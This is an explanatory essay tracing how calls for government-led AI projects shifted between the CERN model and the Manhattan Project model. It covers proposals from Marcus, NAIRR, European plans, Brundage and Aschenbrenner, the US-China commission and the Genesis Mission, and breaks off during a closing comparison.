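# How calls for public AI projects moved from the CERN model to the Manhattan Project model

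## The two models and how the calls changed, 2017 to 2026

In a public AI project, governments wholly or largely fund and direct the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or the computing for it. Private companies build the most capable AI systems today. Since 2017, scientists, policy writers and officials have argued that governments should do some of this work themselves, often citing a precedent to explain what they want.

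Calls for public AI projects repeatedly cite two precedents. In the CERN model, named after the European physics laboratory at Geneva, many states or institutions share a civilian project and publish its results. In the Manhattan Project model, named after the American programme that built the atomic bomb, one state runs a crash programme for its own security, with secrecy and a central command. The best-known American call of 2017 invoked CERN, while the best-known ones of 2024 invoked the Manhattan Project and concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all mental tasks. The calls made between those years do not show a clean switch from one model to the other.

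### CERN and the Manhattan Project

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, runs particle accelerators at Geneva. Twelve states founded it by a treaty of July 1953, and Slovenia became the 25th member in June 2025 (CERN, 2025). Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and its results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". The one exception to this openness is that a state may withhold information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security. Payments rise with national income, but each member state has one vote in the governing Council. The Council sets policy, adopts the budget, publishes audited accounts and appoints the Director-General. Neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any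 government.

The US government decided on a full-scale atomic bomb programme in 1942, after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and gave the job to the Army Corps of Engineers. Brigadier General Leslie Groves commanded the project. *The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012), a history for the US Department of Energy, puts the workforce at 130,000 at its peak and the spending at $2.2 billion by the end of the war. The project had one defined goal, a working bomb, and the test explosion of 16 July 1945 showed that the bomb worked. The project was mostly construction, according to the figures in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013), though people often remember it as a feat of physics. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the uranium and plutonium took around 80 per cent of the money, and Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took 4 per cent.

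The two projects differ widely in who decides, who can see the work, and who can stop it. The same three questions apply equally well to any proposal for AI.

CERN's member governments decide ordinary business by a simple majority and large new programmes by a two-thirds majority. The Manhattan Project's chain of command ran from Groves up to the president. Wellerstein counts fewer than a dozen people with any say in what the bomb was for.

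Anyone can read CERN's results and accounts, but the Manhattan Project hid its purpose from Congress and from most of its own workers. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed wartime science, told President Roosevelt that it would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" to defend a request for funds before an appropriations committee. The early money therefore came from the president's discretionary funds, and officials turned away members of Congress who asked where it was going. Later they told a few legislators about the project so that those legislators would approve further requests and keep the others quiet. Bush had guessed that the project would cost $400 million, and it ended up costing five times that. Despite the secrecy, Soviet spies got deep into the project.

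CERN's member governments have several ways to stop it. Two thirds of the member states can dismiss the Director-General, the Council can refuse a budget, and a state can give notice and leave. If fewer than five members remain, the organisation dissolves. Citizens of member states get the published results but no vote. During the war, nobody outside the Manhattan Project's chain of command had any such power. Scientists at the University of Chicago tried to open a discussion about using the bomb but got no serious hearing. Congress took charge only after the bombings had made the project public. After a bitter argument over military control, it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which moved the whole project from the Army to a five-member civilian commission and created a joint committee of Congress to oversee it. Even then, as Fehner and Gosling note, the government kept its monopoly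 on atomic research.

### The calls

The CERN comparison reached a wide American public through a *New York Times* op-ed by Marcus (2017), who envied the physicists' laboratory because he thought university AI groups were too small, and company ones too narrow, for the hard problems. But the Manhattan Project was already a familiar comparison. In 2019, Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* described calls for a crash effort of that kind as "thick on the ground". It named two people who had made such calls, Oren Etzioni and Ron Brachman, though neither seems to have wanted anything like the original project.

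Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, published his piece in *The Hill*, a Washington political newspaper, in March 2018. His University of Washington page lists its title as "A 'Manhattan Project' for science research". Three weeks earlier he had appeared before a House subcommittee. In the *Written Testimony of Oren Etzioni* (2018), he called superintelligence over-hyped and described software that would read the large volume of new scientific papers and help researchers find, say, a cancer cure already contained in them. He also warned that China meant to lead the field by 2030 and that it would be dangerous for America to slow down. The title and the testimony together suggest a big push to speed up science with AI, and neither mentions a secret programme to build AGI.

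Brachman had managed AI programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, until 2005. At the agency's anniversary conference in September 2018, he said that "some gigantic Manhattan Project" was probably necessary to give an AI system the competence of a three-year-old. His full remark, in the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon plans to spend $2 billion*, is about how hard common sense had proved to be as a research problem, and doesn't mention secrecy or a rival state. DARPA's plan to spend up to $2 billion on AI over five years was announced at the same conference. The bomb had cost the same nominal amount, but the Center for Public Integrity pointed out that the wartime sum would have been worth about $28 billion by 2018.

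A search for the phrase would therefore count 2018 as a Manhattan Project year, even though what the two men wanted did not fit that model. People had been using the phrase loosely for a long time. In 2013 Wellerstein found that someone called for a "new Manhattan Project" almost every week, for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity, even nutritional supplements. Most people who used the phrase meant a lot of public money, quickly. It also had a military sense. Martin and Halina reported that people also applied the comparison to armed forces' efforts to build AGI, and to those of the company DeepMind.

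A larger wave of calls came in 2023, and some of them came before Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*, which opened that July and is usually given as the explanation. In May, *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, repeated a call first made in *Politico*. The paper argued that ordinary government procedures, such as consultations between agencies and comment periods, were too slow, because forecasters on the website Metaculus now expected a weak form of AGI in 2026, whereas two years earlier they had expected it around 2040.

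By the time the film was out, Joon Baek, a software engineer writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, could list separate calls for Manhattan Projects for AI safety, generative AI and military AI. Baek opposed them all and described what they had in common: a huge sum from government, the best minds in one place, and direction from the top. Baek did not include secrecy, but feared that officials would bring it back along with the name. Private companies could also now spend on that scale. Baek put Google's spending on AI research over the previous decade at about $200 billion, while the bomb had cost roughly $30 billion after inflation.

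In 2024, people began using "Manhattan Project" to mean something closer to the original. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read series of essays that AGI would end up as a government project because start-ups could not keep it secure. In November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), and a few months later his department called for a "new Manhattan Project" on social media. That November, President Trump ordered the launch of the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up science with AI, and his order compared its urgency and ambition to those of the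 Manhattan Project.

People still invoked CERN, especially in Europe. In March 2023, LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets, petitioned for a CERN for open-source AI. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, likened the EU's planned AI computing centres to a "CERN for AI".

| Date | Who made the call | Model invoked | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
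| 2017 | Marcus, *New York Times* | CERN | University laboratories are too small and company ones too narrow |
| March 2018 | Oren Etzioni, *The Hill* | Manhattan Project | To advance science research, going by the title |
| September 2018 | Ron Brachman, DARPA conference | Manhattan Project | Machine common sense is very hard to achieve |
| March 2023 | LAION, petition | CERN | To keep large-scale AI research open and independent of a few companies |
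| May 2023 | Foundation for American Innovation | Manhattan Project | AGI may be near and normal government is too slow |
| Summer 2023 | Various, as reported by the Observer Research Foundation | Manhattan Project | AI matters greatly and the wartime project worked |
| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, essays | Manhattan Project | Start-ups cannot keep AGI secure |
| November 2024 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Manhattan Project | To win a race to AGI |
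| February 2025 | Chris Wright, US Energy Secretary | Manhattan Project | The AI race resembles the race for the bomb |
| February 2025 | Ursula von der Leyen, European Commission | CERN | To let all scientists and firms, including small ones, build very large models |
| Mid-2025 | US Department of Energy, social media | Manhattan Project | To win the AI race |
| November 2025 | President Trump, Genesis Mission order | Manhattan Project | To speed up scientific discovery with AI |

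### How much shifted

Nine of these twelve entries invoke the Manhattan Project, but the list cannot show how common the comparison was overall, because it is a selection of prominent documents, most of them American and nearly all in English. Twelve calls collected from Brussels might well give the opposite result. To show that one comparison displaced the other, a study would have to count both phrases year by year in a fixed body of texts and check what each writer meant.

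No published study appears to have done this for AI. The fullest survey is Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023). It sorts 55 analogies by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for, or what it does to the world. The 55 include "critical strategic asset", with nuclear weapons as the example, and "global priority for shared good". CERN comes up separately, among the organisations that people propose to copy. The survey doesn't report how often each analogy is used, and Maas describes it as non-exhaustive. Making Science Public's 2025 overview, *AI metaphor studies*, suggests that other researchers have built taxonomies too.

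The closest thing to a count of these calls is Wellerstein's chart of how often "a Manhattan Project for" and "a new Manhattan Project" appear in Google's digitised books. Both phrases were rare during the Cold War and became more common only after the Soviet Union fell. The chart covers all subjects and predates 2017 by several years, but it still gives a reason for caution, because the phrase was spreading well before anyone applied it to AGI.

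Gibbons judges that the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has "won out" over its many competitors. That may be right, but the comparison covers more than the Manhattan Project. People who want an inspection agency for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, also use it, and many of them would strongly oppose a crash programme.

The strongest evidence of change is in who made the calls. Through 2023 the American calls in the table came from researchers, a former official and think-tank writers. From November 2024 they came from a congressional commission, a cabinet secretary, a federal department and the president. No American official body seems to have supported the CERN model earlier, so this was not a case of officials switching models. The closest Washington came was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme to give academic and non-profit researchers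 data and compute (the processing power needed to train and run AI models). Congress initiated even that through a defence bill. The Energy Department also has its own reasons for invoking the Manhattan Project. It inherited the laboratories that Groves built, and Wright made the "Manhattan Project 2" remark on a visit to the one at Oak Ridge.

The purpose of the calls also changed, though less neatly. In 2018 the comparison stood for the size of a scientific problem, in 2023 largely for the urgency of making AI safe, and in 2024 for a race to AGI against a rival state. Since then, some uses of the comparison have moved back towards science. In *AI-for-Science*, Stewart and Maykish call a national platform for AI-assisted research "a new kind of Manhattan Project", which is close to what Etzioni seems to have had in mind. The White House's science policy report, *A New Golden Age* (2026),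 reprints a letter in which Trump credits the Manhattan Project with the atomic era and then turns to the Apollo Program. He lists the Manhattan Project among other national triumphs, without mentioning military command or secrecy.

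## The case for an open science project

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who wrote the 2017 op-ed, had worked on AI at a university and at Geometric Intelligence, a start-up he founded that Uber later bought. He doubted that university or company laboratories could produce the breakthroughs the field needed.

### Marcus's two proposals

Marcus began with the technical limits of deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck. Here's How to Move It Forward*, he described it as good at finding patterns in huge amounts of data but without any model of how the world works. A system could tell dog breeds apart and still mistake yellow and black stripes for a school bus. Marcus wanted research that combined pattern-finding with such models, and he used machine reading as the test. To read, a machine has to parse sentences, connect them with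 other knowledge and work out what the writer left unsaid. He thought each of those problems would take a single university laboratory a lifetime.

Company laboratories such as Google's and Facebook's were big enough, but they worked to quarterly reports, so they concentrated on tasks such as placing advertisements and screening videos. CERN had thousands of scientists, billions of dollars and tightly defined goals, such as finding the Higgs boson, and it shared its results with the world. OpenAI, one of the largest "open" AI efforts of the time, had about 50 staff. In the full text, which the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted, Marcus ends by proposing an international mission to teach machines to read, and says it would be even better if the mission made AI "a public good, rather than the property of a privileged few".

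Marcus was wrong about the companies. Within about six years they had built general systems that read and write fluently, mostly by making deep learning bigger. His worry about universities held up better, because that approach cost far more than any of them could spend. His point about ownership is stronger now than in 2017, since the companies that solved the problem own the result. But he barely described the institution he wanted, and named no member states, budget or way of making decisions.

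Marcus recalled in *Two models of AI oversight*, in June 2023, that the proposal got "relatively little response". By then he had revived it with a different aim. The shared laboratory he wanted in 2017 was meant to make AI more capable. Testifying to the US Senate on 16 May 2023, he suggested that the world might eventually need an international, neutral organization like CERN that would work on AI safety instead of physics.

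A few weeks later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also called for a CERN for AI, along with an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Marcus was pleased, but he feared that governments would write rules that protected the established companies. He wanted independent scientists and civil society groups to be present whenever politicians met technology executives.

### The National AI Research Resource

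The American plan that did get public money was much smaller than a CERN for AI. In March 2020 John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, the directors of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), called for a National Research Cloud. They argued in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020) that academic researchers no longer had the compute or the data for advanced work. Google had used nearly $1.5 million of compute to train one chatbot, Meena, and no university group could spend that on a single project. The cloud would offer academics affordable compute, secure access to large government datasets, and expert help.

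HAI had persuaded the heads of 22 leading universities to sign a joint letter, but held it back while the signatories dealt with the pandemic. The letter had gone to the president and Congress by the time CSIS, a Washington think tank, published William Crumpler's commentary *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*. Crumpler showed how fast universities were falling behind. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while the normal improvement in chips would have increased it sevenfold.

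Congress quickly took up the idea, attaching an AI act to the annual defence authorisation law, which it passed over a presidential veto in January 2021. The act ordered a 12-member task force to study what became NAIRR. Legislators used Stanford's proposal as a template, according to *US law sets stage for boost to artificial intelligence research*, a *Science* article reposted by Assahifa.

The defence law was partly a convenience, because Congress passes one every year and members attach other measures to it. But NAIRR's backers also made a security argument. Etchemendy and Li warned that neglecting university research would harm national security, and Crumpler pointed to China's interest in AI chips. The National Security Commission on AI, an official advisory body chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, urged the government to build the resource. Because an open research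 programme can have a national-security motive, what the government would do with the money distinguishes the CERN model from the Manhattan Project model better than motive does. Under NAIRR, the government would lend computers to researchers.

In January 2023, the NAIRR Task Force published *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, a plan with a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. Most of that, $2.25 billion, would pay for computing, data, software and training, with a new round of $750 million every two years to keep the resources up to date. Researchers and students at American universities, non-profits and small companies could apply. The plan's four goals were more innovation, a more diverse group of researchers, greater research capacity and more trustworthy AI. Building AGI was not a goal, though the system would be large enough for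 researchers to train some demanding models of their own.

According to Federal News Network, the National Science Foundation (NSF) would house, fund and oversee NAIRR, a steering committee of federal agencies would set its strategy, and an organisation outside government would run it day to day. The task force added a user committee and boards for science, technology and ethics, all of them only advisory. An outside evaluator would cost another $5 million a year. NAIRR would have an open zone for ordinary research and a secure one for legally protected data, making it far less secretive than the bomb programme. It could not start in full until Congress authorised and funded it.

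Congress has not done that. The NSF started a pilot in January 2024, with partners including NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft. In December 2024 a Senate committee reported a bill, *To establish the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (U.S. Senate, 2024), but a bipartisan group of senators had to reintroduce the legislation in 2026. According to MeriTalk, NAIRR still had no permanent status in law as of September 2026, but Government Executive (2026) described it as becoming a permanent part of the NSF's research infrastructure. The accounts are compatible because the agency is making the programme last on its own authority.

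The NSF says the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects, with over 25 private-sector partners. In September 2026 it chose an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, with a partner at the University of Texas, to run NAIRR. The award is $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, according to *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The task force had wanted $55 million to $65 million a year for the operator alone. Bruch also reports that the centre's deputy director called it specifically aligned with the Genesis Mission, President Trump's AI science programme.

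### The objection that NAIRR would strengthen the big companies

In October 2021 two research institutes, AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), advised the task force to recommend against shared computing infrastructure. NAIRR's backers wanted to "democratize" AI research, which a handful of companies dominated. The institutes argued that only those same companies could supply enough compute for years to come, and that they also owned the software tools researchers use. They concluded that public money would go to the dominant companies and academics would become even more dependent on them, which would make it harder to check the companies through regulation and public pressure. The institutes wanted the money spent instead on scholarships, on fellowships for social researchers in federal agencies, and on public forums where people harmed by AI could have a say in its design.

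They also objected to the security case, writing that talk of a "tech cold war" with China served the technology companies and the defence industry by making any attempt to regulate American AI companies look like an attack on the national interest. They called the National Security Commission on AI "very conflicted" because executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle sat on it under Schmidt.

Etchemendy had given the backers' answer months earlier, in a *Science* article. He hoped the government would rent from the commercial cloud companies, because they spend huge sums on keeping their equipment current. A purpose-built public facility, he said, "would be obsolete within a few years". The commission had also wanted to avoid the high start-up costs of a government-run data centre. AI Now and Data & Society quoted Etchemendy's remark as proof of their own point. Both sides expected the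 companies to supply the computers, but they disagreed about whether that was an acceptable way to get academics back into the field.

Obsolescence is a weaker argument against a public facility than it seems, because commercial data centres age too, and their owners pass the cost on to customers. The task force planned new spending every two years, which could have kept public equipment current as long as Congress kept funding it. But Congress has not even established NAIRR in law, so Etchemendy may still have been right to doubt that a public facility would keep up.

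The institutes' prediction has partly come true. Large technology companies are prominent partners in the pilot, though two university supercomputing centres now coordinate the system, and federal and academic providers also contribute. A programme this small has probably not changed the companies' power much.

### Europe's plans

The European proposals went well beyond access to compute. The most detailed is *Building CERN for AI*, which the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published in early 2025. It describes an institution with its own research staff, who would work on making AI reliable and might one day advance the state of the art. The Centre estimates the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The EU, member governments and companies would share the cost.

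The founders would be EU and neighbouring states, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to sensitive work, while partial members would pay less and see only the lower-security research. Each government would send one representative to a governing board, which would appoint and could replace the executive director. A country's voting power would depend partly on how much it had invested, whereas every member of the real CERN has one vote.

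Under the Centre for Future Generations' proposal, two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the institution was keeping to its purpose and publish some of its findings. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on when to enlarge or release a model, and would check that managers followed the safety rules. The governments would make the final decision on a major release. No outside body would formally oversee the governing board, though it would be obliged to serve the citizens of the member countries. Anyone who disliked its decisions would have to work through their own government.

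The Centre chose Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union as the legal basis. This article allows the EU to set up a "joint undertaking", a body in which public and private partners fund research together. The Centre rejected an organisation founded by treaty, like CERN, as too slow for AI. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed. But it has struggled to hire and had only 36 staff in 2023, so the legal form alone would not produce the start-up within government that the Centre wants.

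The rules on publication are less open than CERN's, and the institution would publish less as its models became more capable. At first it would release its models for anyone to use and modify. It would license riskier models to vetted companies, keep the most dangerous ones on its own computers, and let customers use those only remotely.

So far, the EU has set up programmes that look more like NAIRR. Its AI Factories, 19 of them by October 2025, give researchers and start-ups access to public supercomputers and support. The Centre calculated that one factory's €400 million spending limit would buy about 5,000 leading chips, while private companies were building clusters of more than 100,000. The planned "gigafactories", von der Leyen's "CERN for AI", would come close to that private scale. In November 2025 the European Commission also launched a pilot of RAISE, a virtual institute that pools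 compute, data and researchers for AI in science. RAISE is close to CERN in spirit, but it has no central laboratory, and it aims to help scientists use AI, not to build the most capable models.

### Brundage's plan for a secure but open project

In late 2024, Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, proposed something far more ambitious. *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes a civilian project in which companies and countries would pool their work on the most advanced AI and eventually develop it well beyond human intelligence. He argues that because such a technology could threaten everyone, neither a company seeking profit nor a government seeking its own advantage should control it. Pooling would also put the best security and safety engineers, now scattered among competitors, on the same system, and a project with a long lead could slow down when safety required it.

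Under this plan, the partners would first build secure chips and data centres, then agree on how to make AI safe, and only after that combine their efforts to make it more capable. Brundage fears that partners who pooled their capabilities first would have them stolen. The last step would be to spread the benefits around the world, partly by distributing weaker versions of the system.

The model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, would be the thing most worth stealing. Anyone who copies them can run the system without the project's safeguards. Brundage points out that because the weights are only a list of numbers, keeping them secret is the same as keeping them safe from theft. He wants them protected at the highest of the five levels in a framework from RAND, an American research organisation, so that nobody could remove them without a highly visible series of decisions involving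 many people.

These arguments don't apply to the organisation around the weights. If it hid its plans and procedures, outside experts could not find the mistakes in them, and its security would probably suffer. Other countries might also see a secret project as an attempt to race ahead of them, and respond by speeding up their own. So Brundage wants the world to know who can use the system and who can change its behaviour, and wants whistleblowers to be ready to expose any false claims by the leadership. Outside scientists could study the most capable models on site or through special interfaces, without holding a copy.

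The division between secret weights and an open organisation is not entirely clean, because Brundage also wants to try keeping the project's research methods in separate compartments, so that one leaker could not give a rival everything. Groves's managers divided up work on the bomb in much the same way. Unlike CERN, a project that withheld both its weights and its best methods would be withholding the results that rivals most wanted. Brundage accepts that too much compartmentalisation could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project, in which case it would have to rely on its advantage in compute.

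Brundage also acknowledges that the plan could make matters much worse by concentrating power. To address this, he proposes sharing decisions about the technology widely, even though the technology itself would be in one place. Governments and the public would help set the rules for the AI's behaviour and the level of risk to accept. High-stakes choices would need wide agreement, and people chosen at random might make some of them. He only sketches these arrangements, and doesn't settle who would vote or how commercial rights would work.

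The United States would ideally lead from the start, with close allies and the countries that make chips and chip-making machines joining early. China would need to join soon after. To get rivals to join, he suggests small reciprocal steps, in which one company commits 1 per cent of its compute, another matches it, and both then commit more.

Military use is one of the questions he is least sure about. He defines the project as civilian but says it might have to include defensive military work. He expects a CERN for AI and a Manhattan Project for AI to need many of the same security measures, but he prefers the name CERN because he thinks how people first frame a project affects what it becomes.

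## The case for a national-security project

Leopold Aschenbrenner worries about the theft of model weights as much as Brundage does, but concludes that only a national government could protect them. He too had worked at OpenAI, which fired him in April 2024. By his account, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and the company treated that as a leak. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he responded by launching an AGI investment fund alongside his essays.

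### Aschenbrenner's argument

In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he begins his case for a government project with military power. He expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, AI systems much smarter than people. Such systems could design new weapons and break into an enemy's computers, so a lead of a few months might decide a war. He thinks the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. Even a private company building superintelligence would in effect be running a defence project.

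He then argues that companies' security is too weak to stop a determined Chinese effort to steal such a system's weights. Proper protection would mean vetting researchers, watching them constantly, moving them to a secure site and limiting their freedom to leave. Soldiers or police might have to guard the data centres. He thinks the security problem alone is reason enough for a government project.

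The next premise is that a chief executive with sole control of superintelligence could overthrow the government. The executive would not need employees' help, because AI would already have replaced most of them. Aschenbrenner does not trust company boards either. He writes that the laboratories' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI's non-profit board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and had to reinstate him within days.

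Governments, by contrast, have centuries of practice at restraining armed force. The American armed forces could already seize power, but law, courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders together stop them. Aschenbrenner calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the 18th-century statesman who trusted long-tested institutions over newly designed ones.

He adds a safety argument similar to Brundage's. Competing companies would find it hard to slow down, while a single project with a clear lead could delay a training run for three months if it saw worrying signs. He admits he is not confident a government would handle such decisions well. He also wants allies to take part, as Britain did in the Manhattan Project, and would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves.

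A state can guard a private company's buildings and vet its staff without deciding what the company builds, as it does with defence contractors, so the need for security doesn't by itself justify government command. Aschenbrenner's case for command therefore depends on the claim that constitutional checks are safer than company boards. Those checks would have to work inside a secret project during an emergency. He says that hardly anyone has thought about how they would, and he leaves the question open.

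He describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", a forecast that the government will take charge whether or not people like it. He thinks the laboratories would probably merge "voluntarily", under some pressure, and work with the government through defence contracts or a joint venture, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He considers literal nationalisation less likely but does not rule it out. Private companies would develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed.

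On this view, most AI policy is irrelevant. Aschenbrenner says that licensing, safety standards and a public cloud for academics, which NAIRR offers, seem to be a "category error" because they treat superintelligence as an ordinary technology. This criticism is unfair to NAIRR, which was not designed to build or control superintelligence. Academics will need computers whatever happens to the companies that build the most capable models.

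Aschenbrenner expected Washington to start asking in 2026 or 2027 whether it needed an AGI Manhattan Project, and expected the project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. That date hasn't passed. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (May 2026), Dubach checked how Aschenbrenner's forecasts had held up so far and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but most of the political ones were not on course. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the democracies had not formed a coalition. The government had even loosened its export controls.

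Aschenbrenner expected startling progress in AI to bring the government in. Much of that progress has arrived without the political response, which counts against his theory more than a missed date would. He could reply that he always expected the government to act late, as it did in the Covid pandemic, when officials dismissed the danger for weeks and then Congress spent trillions almost at once. A bad enough shock could still prove him right.

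### The commission's recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made 32 recommendations in November 2024. The first was that Congress create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, according to MeriTalk.

The commission's detailed proposals are mostly about procurement. It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to let the executive branch sign them. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* also describes long-term contracts and funding for AI companies. The commission also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders, which suppliers must fill before any others.

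Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, explained it to Axios (2025) in the same terms. He said the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the design to the executive branch. He pointed out that industry had also done the work for the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme. The commission's proposal therefore followed the Manhattan Project in its race, funding and priority, but did not require a secret laboratory or a general in charge.

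Kuiken thought it was critical for America to reach AGI first. When asked about losing control of AGI, he acknowledged the risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice-chair, worried more about complacency than about weak regulation.

The commission offered little evidence that China was in this race. Its 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending the American programme. China's 2017 national AI plan aimed for world leadership by 2030, but it set targets for industry size and research quality rather than launching a crash programme for AGI. The commission's report also refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. The mistake is minor, but it suggests that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the text.

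Kuiken told Axios that America should assume China might surprise it at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. His argument was more persuasive because models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just startled Washington. Still, it would justify a crash programme at any time against any capable rival, because no evidence could count against it. American officials made this kind of mistake in the late 1950s, when they warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles although it had four intercontinental ones and the United States had dozens.

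In February 2025, commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers and officials. Congress was busy with a budget bill, though Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up. The Genesis Mission, the programme whose funding Congress debated in 2026, had a different purpose.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department had already written on social media that "AI is the next Manhattan Project," in a post quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* President Trump's order of November 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), likewise describes America as being in a race for global dominance in AI, but it does not mention AGI.

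Trump told the energy secretary to build the American Science and Security Platform, which would combine government supercomputers, commercial cloud services, federal datasets and AI models. Scientists would use it to train models for their own fields and to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, such as testing a hypothesis. The president's science adviser leads the mission across the government.

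The secretary must vet everyone who uses the platform, and outside partners must follow rules on classified information, privacy and exports. These rules are closer to those of the secure zone planned for NAIRR than to wartime secrecy. The secretary must also report on publications, and officials have announced the research topics and award winners.

The department has kept fairly close to the order's timetable. The secretary had 60 days to send the science adviser at least 20 research challenges, and the adviser then had 30 days to review them. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the department published 26 challenges on 12 February 2026, within the combined 90 days.

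The department's next big deadline was 21 August, 270 days after the order, by which time it was to seek to demonstrate a first working capability on at least one challenge. It showed the platform a month early, on 22 July, in a pre-recorded video. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) describes applause before and after the video, but also some disappointment that the demonstration was not live. The video showed users choosing a commercial model and starting work without waiting for procurement. This service is useful, but a recording is weaker evidence of a working capability than a scientific result produced on the platform.

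The first annual report was due to the president on 24 November 2026. The Department of Energy published its own tally that day. *FACT SHEET* (2026) lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions, 33 challenges, 20 participating agencies and a new supercomputer called Lux. The order does not require the secretary to publish the annual report, and the tally doesn't show whether the president received it.

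Much of this work looks like ordinary public science. Universities lead 168 of the first 278 awards, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Officials also call the technology "Super Intelligence", though Aschenbrenner meant something very different by the word. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) applies the label to tools for mapping underground heat, designing enzymes and simulating a fusion device.

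Military work is a limited part of the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists challenges that include childhood cancer and the electricity grid, as well as designing, testing and certifying nuclear weapon components faster and tracing nuclear material to its source. The Energy Department looks after the country's nuclear weapons, so some work of this kind was likely.

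The department has gone in the opposite direction from Aschenbrenner on openness. In August 2026 it announced a family of open-weight models for science, whose weights outsiders will be able to download. It is building the first, Genesis-Science-1, with a company called Arcee, according to *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026). Releasing a specialised science model is much less risky than releasing a superintelligence, but the Manhattan Project never released anything comparable.

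The government also depends on the companies that Aschenbrenner expected it to absorb. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that by October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and others had pledged $2.4 billion in tools and computing. These companies lend their systems to the mission but still run their own businesses.

Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, says a lack of money limits it. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Gil has also had to deny that his office is diverting other research money to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission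 Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). He has to ask for money in public and can be refused, whereas Groves's project could draw on money that most of Congress knew nothing about.

The mission also has no goal as definite as building a bomb. Its main aim is to double the productivity of American science within a decade, and no single test could show that it had succeeded. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the department to simplify its goals and choose challenges with measurable outcomes. It also thinks Congress should insist on clear goals and then support the programme.

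### Does the comparison hold?

In 2019, Martin and Halina, a historian and a philosopher of science, described five differences between AI and the Manhattan Project. One was that success was harder to define for AI. The test explosion showed that the bomb worked, but researchers could not agree on what would count as AGI. Physicists had also done most of the necessary science before 1942, while nobody understood the principles of intelligence.

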